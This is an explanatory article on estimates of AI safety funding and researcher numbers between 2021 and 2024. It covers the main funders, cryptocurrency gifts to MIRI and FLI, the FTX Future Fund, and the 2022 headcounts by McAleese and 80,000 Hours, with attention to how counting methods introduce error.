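# Estimates of AI Alignment Funding and Headcount, 2021–2024

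## What is counted, who gives the money, and the estimates made before 2021

AI safety is work meant to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, including human extinction. At the start of the 2020s it was a small field made up of some university groups, a few non-profits, teams inside a handful of companies, and people working alone on small grants. No statistical office keeps figures on the field, so its size is known only through estimates that researchers and forum writers put together from grant databases, staff pages and a good deal of guesswork. Those estimates matter most for 2021 to 2024, when the field received some very large gifts, lost a major funder when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and then, by some accounts, recovered.

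In everyday use, "AI safety" also covers problems such as self-driving car crashes and biased hiring software, but people who count the field mostly exclude these. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese defines AI safety as work that reduces existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. He treats "AI alignment" as a synonym, though many writers use that term only for one problem within the field, designing AI systems that do what their users intend.

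McAleese also divides the field into technical and non-technical AI safety. Technical AI safety is machine-learning or conceptual research on making systems safe, including interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model) and evaluations (tests of what a system can or will do). Non-technical AI safety covers governance, policy, strategy and what he calls meta-level work, such as his own attempt to count researchers. He considers his technical figures more reliable because technical research has a clearer definition.

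### Why anyone counts

People estimate the size of the field to judge how neglected it is. Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where a given amount of money or effort does the most good, favours problems that few others are working on. McAleese writes that the value of extra work in an area is proportional to how neglected the area is. Returns diminish because early researchers take the most promising problems and later ones take what is left. If progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers N, one more researcher adds an amount proportional to 1/N, so a newcomer to a field of 100 contributes a hundred times as much as a newcomer to a field of 10,000. The logarithm is an assumption, and it could easily fail in a very small field, where newcomers have hardly anyone to learn from.

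In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech quotes several such estimates, including one from 2017 by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. He writes that these figures helped convince him that AI safety was the best thing to work on. By 2020 he had come to think they were too low.

### The funders

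Most of the philanthropic money in the tallies comes from a few donors with ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest of them throughout 2021–2024. Its money comes mainly from the fortune Dustin Moskovitz made from Facebook and Asana, which he and his wife, Cari Tuna, are giving away. It also funds global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) puts Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant at about $257,000 and its average at $1.67 million, which means that a few very large grants make up much of the total.

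The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has made grants since 2019, usually in two rounds a year, mainly with money from Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype. Its median AI safety grant is $100,000. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes smaller grants, with a median of $25,000, and much of its money goes to individuals who are retraining or doing independent research. Only about two-thirds of its grants concern AI. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the LTFF was already shifting towards individuals in 2020, while Open Philanthropy and SFF continued to make large grants to established organizations. The FTX Future Fund came later, opening in February 2022 and closing that November.

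Companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also fund safety research, but through salaries and computing costs, which don't appear in grant databases.

### Two methods and their errors

The usual way to estimate funding is a funder tally, which means picking out the AI safety grants from those each funder has published and adding them up by year. For headcount, the usual method is an organization count, which means listing every organization in the field, guessing how many of its staff do relevant work, and adding a figure for people who work alone. McAleese has used both methods. He takes his staff numbers from organizations' web pages where he can, then from people who work there, then from lists of authors on publications, and as a last resort from LinkedIn.

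A careful headcount uses full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each work twenty hours a week in the field count as one researcher. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023) describes FTEs as the ideal measure but says the number is difficult to estimate. One difficulty is that staff pages rarely show how people divide their time.

Both methods depend on where the field ends, and there is no agreement on that. Leech objected that the usual counts leave out academics whose work is relevant to AI safety but is not labelled that way. He started from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and estimated what fraction of their work was relevant. The fraction has two parts. The first is the share of AI work that addresses present-day safety problems, multiplied by the share of that safety work that also helps with advanced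 AI. The second is the share of AI work that makes systems more capable, multiplied by its overlap with present-day safety, and again by the share of present-day safety work that helps with advanced AI. He then cut the result by 80 per cent because he thought research aimed at something else helps less with the problem.

A small change in the assumed fraction affects the estimate far more than anything else does. If the fraction is 1 per cent, the lower headcount gives 840 people, or 168 after the discount, which is more than most contemporary counts of the whole field. Leech warned readers not to trust the average outputs of his models.

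Commenters on his post accepted that the overlap exists but doubted that it mattered much. One thought alignment probably needs people who are deliberately trying to solve it, and guessed that the groups included in the usual counts did about 70 per cent of the work by value. Another pointed out that the same reasoning would make animal welfare a crowded cause, given how many academics study animals. This is a fair reply to the claim about neglect, but anyone making a count still has to decide which professors to include.

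Timing distorts the money figures more than the headcounts. A commitment is money a funder has promised, often for several years, and a disbursement is money it has paid out. Grant databases usually record the whole commitment in the year of the award. A hypothetical funder might award $2 million in one-year grants every year and, in 2020, also promise one laboratory $9 million, payable in three equal yearly installments.

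| Year | Commitments | Disbursements |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2m | $2m |
| 2020 | $11m | $5m |
| 2021 | $2m | $5m |
| 2022 | $2m | $5m |

Measured by commitments, funding rises sharply in 2020 and falls by more than 80 per cent in 2021, but the laboratory had $3 million to spend in each of the three years. A real case is Open Philanthropy's 2021 award of $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. McAleese attributes the swings in the funder's yearly totals to such grants.

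Averaging over several years helps, and 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) does so for this reason, but averaging doesn't fully solve the problem. In the example, commitments for 2019 to 2021 average $5 million a year and disbursements average $4 million, because the last $3 million of the big grant is paid after 2021.

Regranting, where one funder gives money to another that makes its own grants, can lead to double counting. If Open Philanthropy gives the LTFF $1 million and the LTFF grants it to forty people at $25,000 each, adding up the two funders' databases gives $2 million, though researchers received only $1 million. This is a real risk because about 40 per cent of the LTFF's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. McAleese avoids it by leaving Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF out of his total.

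Double counting is harder to catch when money passes through more organisations. Seb Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a tally for the Centre for Effective Altruism, describes a strategy research centre at Oxford that Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy funded through the Future of Life Institute. Farquhar counted this money once, under Oxford, and acknowledged that he might have missed other cases.

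Some grants reach the databases late, and some never do. A tally made in January will miss awards from the previous autumn that the funder has not yet posted, so the latest year's total will look too low and may seem to show a decline. Private donors often publish nothing. 80,000 Hours guessed that donors other than Open Philanthropy gave $30 million a year to long-term causes or to building the movement, after roughly adding up donations from the medium-sized donors its writer knew about and rounding up a bit.

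### Money before 2021

Farquhar's figures are the earliest yearly series. He added up the budgets of organizations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, rather than the grants they received, and counted part of the budget where only part of an organization's work qualified. As far as he could, he entered money in the year when the work happened. For grants that the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015, he assumed that the recipients spent nothing that year, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. He also counted companies, at a very rough $300,000 per safety researcher, including overheads and computing.

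On this basis the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at two institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. Part of the growth came from a higher cost per researcher. In Farquhar's model, a researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI would cost about ten times as much, whether or not the research got any better.

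Later writers, including McAleese, usually cite about $9 million for 2017. In his original article, Farquhar forecast $10.5 million, which he called a very loose guess. Leech quotes a total of $9.09 million from Farquhar and dates it to 2018, so the $9 million figure probably comes from a later version of the tally. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

80,000 Hours put 2019 funding for work on risks from AI at about $40 million, counting only donors who gave under the banner of effective altruism. Its writer made the estimate in early 2020 and published it in August 2021. He averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, made minor adjustments, and then divided a guessed $30 million from other donors among causes according to his impressions. Risks from AI received about a tenth of the estimated $416 million total, compared with $185 million for global health.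 He asked readers to treat the figures as extremely rough and had not checked them with the people involved.

The later figure is more than four times the one from two years earlier. Spending very likely rose, but the two figures don't give a reliable growth rate because they count different things. Farquhar counted work as it happened and included the companies' own researchers. The later estimate counts money promised by one set of donors, some of it for work after 2019, and leaves out the companies.

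Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated in his book *The Precipice* that between $10 million and $50 million was spent on reducing AI risk in 2020, according to McAleese. The book came out that same year, so the estimate cannot rest on a full year's accounts. The $40 million figure falls within Ord's range, but so would many others, since the top of the range is five times the bottom.

### People before 2021

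The headcounts are even rougher. McAleese lists about 50 people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2020, citing a 2018 Vox article, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*. But the article already included that figure in December 2018, without a source. The figure therefore describes 2018 at the latest, and it is unknown how the people were counted.

Leech collected several lists in 2020, and their sizes varied widely depending on whom they included. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical alignment research, and he knew that 37 of them worked on alignment full-time. A review of the 2019 literature covered about 110 AI researchers who had published that year. An 80,000 Hours mailing group on AI safety had 400 members, almost all junior. AI Watch, Issa Rice's database of people and positions in the field, then listed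 778 people, many of them inactive or working on other catastrophic risks. Missing dates are a major problem with AI Watch. In a later copy, 6,172 of 9,061 positions have no known end date, so it is often impossible to tell who has left.

80,000 Hours used a 2019 survey of effective altruists to estimate that about 430 of the movement's most engaged members were working on AI, more than eight times the Vox figure. The estimate relies on people's own descriptions of their work and does not separate technical research from policy or other work.

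McAleese cites a presentation that put the number of full-time technical alignment researchers in 2021 at fewer than 100. The source appears to be the State of AI report (2021), an annual slide deck on AI industry and research. Its executive summary gives a lower figure, fewer than 50 full-time researchers at the major AI labs. State of AI's *2022 report launch* (2022) gives the previous year's number as under 100 at large labs. Both figures cover only large labs, so they exclude people in small organizations or working alone on an LTFF grant.

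## Large gifts and the FTX Future Fund, 2021 to mid-2022

Total funding is hardest to estimate for 2021 and 2022 because it depends heavily on a few very large sums. In 2021 two institutes received gifts in cryptocurrency. One gift was worth more on paper than the total that Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF have ever given to AI safety, which is about $400 million by McAleese's figures. Open Philanthropy also made two unusually large awards that year. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund promised tens of millions of dollars to AI safety projects, but some recipients may never have received the money or may have had to return it.

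### Gifts in cryptocurrency

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor in 2021 and $4 million from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Buterin gave ether, Ethereum's currency, which is heavily traded every day, so the $4 million figure is fairly reliable.

MIRI was shrinking when the gifts arrived. It had announced in December 2020 that the research projects it launched in 2017 had been disappointing, and most of its engineers left as it wound that work down. A forum writer with an investment background who reviewed AI safety organizations for donors every year reported in December 2021 that MIRI had spent about $7.5 million in 2020 and a similar amount in 2021, and planned to spend about $6 million in 2022. It had around $30 million in cash and pledges, or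 about five years of spending at the planned 2022 rate. Counting gifts instead of spending would put MIRI's 2021 funding at $19.6 million, more than twice what it spent that year.

Buterin made a far bigger gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks as well as AI. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values it at $665.8 million. The gift was in Shiba Inu, a new cryptocurrency. Its paper value was the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price, but selling so many tokens would push the price down. A commenter on *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M in ETH to GiveWell* noted that the new currencies Buterin gave to two other charities lost much of their value as soon as the news spread.

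FLI raised around $500 million from the tokens Buterin donated, although he had expected it to sell no more than $10–25 million worth, according to *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a news item from the cryptocurrency exchange BingX. Intellispect's *Future of Life Institute*, a summary of the institute's tax filing, gives total revenue of $549.5 million for 2021. This is less than the paper value of the gift alone, probably because FLI recorded a loss when it sold the tokens.

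Buterin's low expectation may explain why McAleese's chart leaves out the $665 million but includes $25 million in cryptocurrency for FLI. The review for donors also valued Buterin's gift to FLI at $25 million when he made it, and said it was probably worth more by December. It reported that FLI was using the gift for a new grant programme. The $25 million is probably an early value for the same gift, or the part of it that FLI had set aside for grants. The reviewer does not seem to have known that FLI was holding more than half a billion dollars.

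The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $16.1 million in 2021, so it still had nearly all the money at the end of the year. Its accounts for 2022 and 2023 show that its net assets fell from $537.1 million at the start of 2022 to $11.6 million at the end. It lost $150.8 million on investments and granted $372.7 million to charitable organizations not named in its accounts. It seems more likely that these were affiliated charities or funds that hold money for later use than research groups, because research grants of that size, several times what the field's main funders award in a year, would have been hard to miss. If they were research groups, 2022 was by far the field's best-funded year.

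The spending that can be traced is much smaller. Apart from those grants, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent about $6.3 million in 2022. Its *2024 FLI Audited Financials* lists total expenses, including grants, of $16.3 million in 2023 and $17.4 million in 2024. A commenter on McAleese's post had guessed that FLI did not know how to spend its money and would spend far less than $30 million in 2024, and the spending forecast was about right. At $17 million a year, $500 million would last almost thirty years. FLI also spends part of each year's budget on nuclear and biological risks.

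McAleese does not explain why he leaves the gift out, but the choice is easy to defend. Including it would have given his chart an enormous peak in 2021 and a collapse in 2022, although the gift paid for hardly any research in 2021. However, a tally that leaves the gift out never counts the money, even when FLI spends it. InfluenceWatch reports that, by FLI's account, Buterin's gift covered most of the institute's 2023 deficit.

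### Multi-year awards and the 2021 total

Open Philanthropy's 2021 award to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) distorts the figures in the same way on a smaller scale. The award was $11 million over five years, or $2.2 million a year if spread evenly. The pandemic kept CHAI's 2021 spending below plan, at only $1.25 million from all sources. Counting the whole award in 2021 therefore gives a figure almost nine times what CHAI spent that year. Ville and Jona, two forum writers who surveyed the funding landscape in 2023, warn that organizations account for multi-year grants in different ways, so adding up several funders' figures can mix whole awards with annual amounts.

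The review for donors estimated that Open Philanthropy gave about $68.5 million to AI work in the twelve months before December 2021, including part of some grants that were only partly about AI. Two recipients received 86 per cent of this: $47 million went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, and $12 million went to CHAI by the reviewer's count, slightly more than McAleese's figure. The other recipients shared $9.5 million.

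CSET is also a borderline case. The reviewer described its work as mainly about near-term AI issues, and a strict definition of AI safety would exclude most of it. Excluding CSET lowers Open Philanthropy's total for the year from $68.5 million to $21.5 million.

The reviewer estimated that the other two regular funders, SFF and the LTFF, gave AI work $13.8 million out of $19.4 million and roughly $3.3 million (about two-thirds) out of $4.96 million, respectively. The estimates for all three funders total $85.6 million. This total includes some double counting, because SFF's largest grant of the year was $2.1 million to the LTFF.

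Even for the LTFF, the reviewer had the right numbers only because the fund's managers shared drafts with him. On 20 December 2021 the running total on the fund's website was about eight months out of date and was missing 55 grants worth about $3.5 million, most of what the fund gave that year. The LTFF had also begun to let people apply anonymously, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what a grant was for.

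The table starts from the reviewer's estimates for the three funders and shows how much the 2021 total depends on how the large sums are counted. Every row from the third on includes the MIRI gifts, and the last three rows use alternative values for the same FLI gift.

| What the total includes | 2021 total |
|---|---|
| Three funders, with one year of the CHAI grant | $77m |
| Three funders, with the whole CHAI grant | $86m |
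| Plus the two gifts to MIRI | $105m |
| Plus the FLI gift at $25m | $130m |
| Plus the FLI gift at $500m, roughly what it sold for | $605m |
| Plus the FLI gift at $665m, its paper value | $770m |

McAleese's rules for the gifts correspond to the $130 million row, though his data on the three funders may differ from the reviewer's. The first two rows are a better guide to how much safety work donors paid for in 2021, though even they include money that CSET and CHAI would spend later. The last two rows are closer to how much money the field held.

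The reviewer asked organizations about important arrivals and departures but did not count researchers. He concluded that the field was growing in both money and people. Some of the apparent growth came from people changing employers. Most of OpenAI's safety team left in December 2020. The majority of them founded Anthropic, while Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center. Counting only the new organizations would have shown rapid growth, even though these people were already doing safety work.

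The reviewer found that many of the non-profits were well funded, and he complained that several of those doing the best research were poor places to donate because they already had the money they needed. The Alignment Research Center was hiring but did not want donations. Redwood Research, a Berkeley group that began public alignment research in 2021, did not expect to produce much more with more funding. By contrast, AI Impacts, a small strategy group, had been down to one or two people for most of the year and had only about six months of its planned 2022 budget in hand.

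### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund entered this field in February 2022 with much larger plans. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reports that FTX said in March that it would deploy $1 billion through the fund at $100 million a year. The fund supported pandemic prevention and other work on the long-term future as well as AI safety.

By July the Future Fund had reported $132 million in grants and investments across all causes, passing its yearly rate in about five months. Commenters on Tyler Maule's *Historical EA funding data* (2022) used the fund's own report to break the total down into about $97 million for the long-term future and $34 million for building the effective altruism movement. Of the $97 million, $30 million went to biosecurity, $20 million to AI, and smaller amounts to areas such as economic growth and relations between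 great powers. AI therefore received about 15 per cent of the $132 million.

The $20 million went to 76 grants. The largest was $5 million to Ought, a non-profit, for Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, received $1.5 million for work on alignment theory. Other grants were much smaller, such as $50,000 for six months of one person's safety research. McAleese puts the fund's acceptance rate at 4 per cent, compared with 19 per cent and 54 per cent in two LTFF rounds in 2021.

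*Historical EA funding data* is the best record of the funding as it appeared at the time. Maule published it in August 2022, having compiled the data partly for an article in *Time*. He consolidated the grants that effective altruist funders had made public since 2012, which totalled $2.6 billion, about 63 per cent of it for global health. He left out areas such as criminal justice reform, which he considered out of scope, and made no allowance for undocumented donors. These omissions are one reason his figure for 2019 differs from that of 80,000 Hours, which included both.

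Maule's main categories combine AI with biosecurity and other work on catastrophic risk, and he has no figures on staff. For the combined category he had recorded $139.5 million so far in 2022, with $97 million from the Future Fund and $42.5 million from Open Philanthropy. He projected around $200 million for the whole year, after adjusting for Open Philanthropy's delay in announcing grants. The grants it had published by August ran roughly to June, and in earlier years 49 per cent of its giving had fallen between January and June. He therefore divided the $42.5 million by 0.49, which gives about $87 million.

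Maule also expected the Future Fund to keep giving. For movement building, for example, he projected that its recorded $35 million would rise to $41.6 million by the end of the year. The projection was a reasonable guess in August, and he called his 2022 estimates a bit speculative, but using the $200 million as a record of what happened would overstate that year's funding.

These databases are easy to misread. In the comments, one reader sorted Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants by label, found only $1.8 million for AI, and concluded that the Future Fund had given more than ten times as much. Maule replied that this was wrong, because the downloadable file keeps only one label when a grant has both "Longtermism" and "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". A single grant of over $13 million from March 2022 appeared only under "Longtermism". Including it brings Open Philanthropy's AI total to about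 $15 million, which means the Future Fund gave about a third more.

McAleese, writing after the fund had closed, used its database to estimate that it gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. His figure is higher than the $20 million mainly because it covers a longer period. He leaves out every grant made after 1 August because, he explains, recipients had to return many donations they had received in the three months before FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

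The three months come from United States bankruptcy law, which lets a bankrupt company's estate reclaim some payments made in the 90 days before the filing, to stop a failing firm from favouring some creditors over others. A grant from the spring of 2022 was safer than one from September, but the August date is only a rough dividing line because the law also allows claims on older payments where there was fraud. The cutoff can also exclude too much, since someone who received a grant in late August and kept it had money for research.

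McAleese's cut-off does not exclude grants that the fund announced before August but never paid, so he warns that the $32 million figure could be too high. If a quarter of it went unpaid, the 2022 total for the field should be $8 million lower, and if none was paid, $32 million lower. Funding rises by an average of about $13 million a year across McAleese's whole chart, so the largest possible correction equals about two and a half years of average growth. Any such correction would lower the 2022 total and leave 2023 unchanged, making the fall between the two years smaller.

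## Counts of researchers made in 2022

Two headcounts from late 2022 both put the number of people working on AI safety at about 400. Stephen McAleese published his in September, and Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours finished his in December. The totals are not independent, because Hilton used McAleese's table as one of his three inputs. Both men also had to decide who belongs in the field. Counts of policy researchers and academics differ by a factor of two or three because people made that decision differently.

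### McAleese's table

McAleese based *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* on two lists of organizations, naming 21 that did technical research and 12 that did non-technical work. He estimated the number of full-time-equivalent researchers at each and grouped everyone else under "Other" in each list. He counted anyone working on AI safety as a researcher, including engineers and analysts.

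Where McAleese had to rely on publications instead of staff pages, he counted authors. For DeepMind, he collected the papers tagged as safety research and counted their unique authors. For OpenAI, he decided himself which papers were about safety. This method counts people who helped with one safety paper and spent the rest of the year on something else. It also misses anyone who worked on safety full-time but published nothing.

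| Technical group | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 80 | 15–150 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | 25 | 5–50 |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 10–20 |
| Six groups with 10 people each | 60 | 30–114 |
| Ten groups with 8 people or fewer | 45 | 24–74 |
| Total | 277 | 99–558 |

Each row in McAleese's table has a 95 per cent interval, and he got 99 and 558 by adding up all the low ends and all the high ends. That range is too wide for a 95 per cent interval on the total, because every row would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either end. If the errors were independent, an overestimate at one group would tend to offset an underestimate at another, and taking the square root of the sum of their squares would give a range of roughly 200 to 375. The real uncertainty probably lies between the two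 ranges, since some mistakes affect many rows at once, such as counting graduate students at every university as full-time researchers.

The non-technical list adds up to 86 people, with a range of 41 to 203. It includes 10 people each at CSET, the Centre for the Governance of AI, OpenAI and DeepMind. McAleese had low confidence in the two company figures and gave each a range of 1 to 20.

McAleese then rounded 277 to 300, 86 to 100 and the total of 363 to 400. The rounding adds 37 people, more than he counted at any single organization. He had some reason to round up, since he thought he had probably missed some groups, but he also wrote in his conclusion that around 100 was the right order of magnitude "to be conservative". Later writers mostly repeat the rounded figures, and McAleese uses them for 2022 in his recount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025).

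### The people outside the listed groups

The largest entry in the technical table is "Other", with 80 people, or 29 per cent of the total. It covers independent researchers, academics outside the listed groups, people in training programmes, and master's and PhD students working on AI safety.

McAleese's table originally had a row for the Alignment Forum, based on the number of people who had posted there. Thomas Kwa, a commenter, objected that most of these people weren't independent and that McAleese had therefore counted them twice. He found that four or five of the people who wrote the year's top posts already belonged to groups in the table, including Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Kwa also warned about double counting at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. He thought it had about 6 mentors and 31 fellows that summer.

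McAleese accepted the objection. He looked up everyone who had posted on the forum in roughly the previous six months and kept those who didn't work at a listed organization. He then merged them with his row for independent researchers, for a total of 80. This row is the most carefully researched in the table, though he still gave it a range of 15 to 150.

The forum is less useful for estimating how much time people spend on research, because a single post in six months could come from a full-time researcher working on something difficult or from a student with one idea. McAleese fitted a curve known as Lotka's law to the posting data. Under this law, the number of people who have written X posts is C/Xⁿ, where C is the number who have written exactly one. With C at 80 and n at 2.3, about 80 people had posted once in six months, 16 twice and 6 three times. These 80 people are a different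 group from the 80 in "Other", though the two groups probably overlap.

Commenters also got McAleese to lower his figures for CHAI, from 30 to 25, and MIRI, from 15 to 10. The CHAI figure still looks generous, because a forum writer who checked CHAI's website that summer counted only 24 staff, including visiting fellows and assistants. Another commenter thought that many of the people on the site didn't do safety research, but was sure that more than five did.

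The OpenAI figure may be high too. A year later, a commenter on the same post put the company's Superalignment team at about 20 people, citing its leader Jan Leike, and guessed that an earlier alignment team had only 5 to 10. McAleese's estimate of 20 could still be right if enough people elsewhere in the company worked on safety, but he seems to have counted paper authors rather than team members.

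### The dispute over policy researchers

A commenter called Mauricio argued that McAleese's total for non-technical researchers, then 93, should be about 55. He said that CSET didn't focus on AI safety and that the Stanford and Berkeley existential risk initiatives had no full-time non-technical researchers. He also thought that two research centres at Cambridge had only a few relevant people between them, not the 15 McAleese had counted.

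McAleese agreed with much of this and revised the list over several days. The changes he and the commenters recorded add up to the full difference between the old and final totals.

| Change to the non-technical list | People |
|---|---|
| Total when Mauricio replied | 93 |
| Stanford and Berkeley initiatives removed | −15 |
| GoodAI, a company, moved to the technical list | −10 |
| Two Cambridge centres cut from 15 to 7 | −8 |
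| Epoch AI cut from 10 to 4 | −6 |
| Future of Life Institute cut from 5 to 4 | −1 |
| Rethink Priorities and Open Philanthropy added | +13 |
| OpenAI and DeepMind raised from 5 to 10 each | +10 |
| "Other" row added | +10 |
| Final total | 86 |

McAleese removed 40 people from the list and added 33, so the total fell by only 7. Most of the cuts are well supported, because Mauricio and McAleese had checked team pages. Some of the additions have much weaker support. McAleese doubled the OpenAI figure after a commenter wrote that there were "more than 5", and then doubled the DeepMind figure as well. For "Other", he started with about 45 Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance", found about 8 people who weren't at a listed organization, and entered 10, though Mauricio thought 4 was closer.

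McAleese and Mauricio never agreed on how many people to count at CSET. McAleese kept his estimate at 10 because he saw a core group of about 5 people with another 20 to 30 around them, and about half of CSET's 20 or more publications that year seemed to concern AI governance. Mauricio replied that he had learned from a reliable source that well under 10 people there focused on safety. How CSET is counted affects the headcount much less than it affects the 2021 funding figures. CSET accounts for 10 of the 363 people in McAleese's table, but in the review for donors it received $47 million of the $68.5 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI work.

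In July 2022 a forum user called Locke_USA, who had worked in policy for more than three years, used a much narrower definition and guessed that about 25 people were doing relevant, high-quality AI policy work. He left out academic strategy research and doubted that any honest list of people working on government policy would exceed 75. McAleese's definition includes strategy research and even meta-level work such as his own post, so his rounded figure of 100 and Locke_USA's 25 can both be right. But McAleese's figure is four times Locke_USA's and nearly twice Mauricio's.

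### The growth model

McAleese also estimated how fast the field was growing. He had a headcount only for 2022, so he assumed that each technical group had started with nobody in the year it was founded and had added the same number of people every year until 2022. DeepMind, which he dated to 2012, had 20 safety researchers in 2022, so the model gives it 2 in 2013, 4 in 2014 and so on. He added up the groups for each year and fitted an exponential curve to the totals. The curve rises by about 28 per cent a year from 2000, which means the field doubles roughly every three years.

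The 28 per cent figure therefore comes mostly from founding dates and one year's staff numbers. The model adds two-thirds of a person to MIRI every year from 2000 to 2022, although most of MIRI's engineers left after it wound down its research projects at the end of 2020. The model also shows OpenAI's safety staff growing steadily through the period when many of them left to start Anthropic, and it counts nobody at Anthropic in 2021.

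Under the rule, McAleese's table of founding dates gives a total of about 137 people in 2021 and 237 in 2022, if groups founded in 2022 are counted at full size that year. Of the 100 additional people, 69 belong to groups founded in 2021 or 2022. Many of those 69 were probably working on AI safety before their groups existed.

Other errors are harder to assess because they bias the growth estimate in opposite directions. The table omits groups that closed before 2022, which makes earlier headcounts too low and growth look faster. If a company hired its first safety researcher years after it was founded, the model counts too many people there in the early years, which makes growth look slower. McAleese described his start dates for three academic groups as rough guesses but thought they made little difference to the result. The assumption of steady growth within each group probably matters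 more.

The table behind the curve also uses figures from before the revisions, including 30 people at CHAI, 15 at MIRI and 50 from the Alignment Forum. It totals 237 people, compared with 277 in the main table. The fitted curve passes through about 200 in 2022 and, growing at 28 per cent a year, reaches 1,000 in 2028. But in his conclusion, McAleese predicted growth from 300 in 2022 to 1,000 by 2030, which requires only about 16 per cent a year. He gave a range of 10 to 30 per cent for the growth of both organizations and researchers, which fits his evidence better than any single rate.

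When the forum user Vaipan later asked for a newer figure, McAleese applied the 28 per cent to all 400 people, including the policy researchers, whom the model did not cover.

### Hilton's first estimate

80,000 Hours published an estimate before McAleese did. In August, Hilton (2022) estimated in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* that about 300 people worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI, two-thirds of them in technical research. His 90 per cent interval ran from 100 to 1,500. He spent three or four hours on the estimate and used a single source, Issa Rice's database AI Watch. He guessed what proportion of each organization's listed employees worked directly on the problem.

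McAleese had to guess because AI Watch lists far more people than work on AI safety. The June 2024 copy of the site lists 363 people at OpenAI, many of them in ordinary company jobs. McAleese counted 30 there for 2022, across technical and policy work. About 90 per cent of the positions in the June 2024 copy have no label for how they relate to AI safety. According to the site, a listing is mostly a "sociological indication" that someone is associated with the AI safety community.

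AI Watch also had large gaps in 2022. A commenter on McAleese's post looked through it that autumn and couldn't find Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center, Apart Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI or several well-known researchers. He thought it strange that the most visible introductions to AI safety relied on such a flawed database. Both 80,000 Hours and the official introduction to effective altruism gave figures of about 300 and cited AI Watch.

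Those two figures measured different things. Hilton's 300 was for the whole field. Benjamin Todd, also of 80,000 Hours, told McAleese that he had used 300 for technical researchers in the introduction to effective altruism, where he noted that the figure was more likely to be too high than too low. Todd was pleased that he and McAleese were "pretty close". Their figures for technical researchers match, but Hilton's estimate, which drew on some of the same evidence, implied only 200.

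### The 400 figure from 80,000 Hours

On 19 December 2022 Hilton raised his estimate to about 400. He explained his method the following month on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023). He counted researchers, engineers and others who worked directly on technical safety, strategy or governance. He left out people still training for such work, engineers who built AI systems that safety researchers might happen to use, and people working on related problems, such as the risk of war between great powers, even if their work might indirectly make an AI catastrophe less likely. These rules also excluded his own time writing about AI risk for 80,000 Hours.

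Hilton made three estimates and combined them. The first used AI Watch again, this time looking at the number of researchers and other staff at each organization, both overall and in 2022. The second adapted Gavin Leech's 2020 estimate, which included a share of academic computer science. The third used McAleese's table, with a few organizations moved between categories.

| Input | Technical | 90% interval | Governance and strategy | 90% interval |
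|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 | 76–536 | 151 | 51–359 |
| Leech, adapted | 580 | 125–1,848 | 100 | 48–268 |
| McAleese, adapted | 267 | 110–552 | 81 | 36–193 |

He combined the three numbers by taking their geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product. A single very high number affects this mean less than it affects an ordinary average.

Technical: (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

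Governance and strategy: (151 × 100 × 81)^(1/3) ≈ 107

Together these come to about 420. Hilton gave the total as "around 400", with about three-quarters of the people in technical research. An ordinary average would have given 348 and 111, or about 460 in total.

Hilton's final 90 per cent interval was 200 to 1,000. He assumed that the estimates were roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. An error by a factor of two is then equally likely in either direction, so the interval stretches further above the central figure than below it. The geometric means of the three inputs' low ends and high ends are about 150 and 1,080. Hilton's interval is somewhat narrower, which makes sense if he assumed that some of the errors in the inputs would cancel out.

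The three inputs differ more than is apparent from the final figure. AI Watch and McAleese's table have almost identical totals, 347 and 348, but governance and strategy account for 44 per cent of the people in AI Watch and 23 per cent in McAleese's table. Leech's total is 680. The same method gives about 340 people without Leech's count, about 480 without AI Watch, and 460 without McAleese's table.

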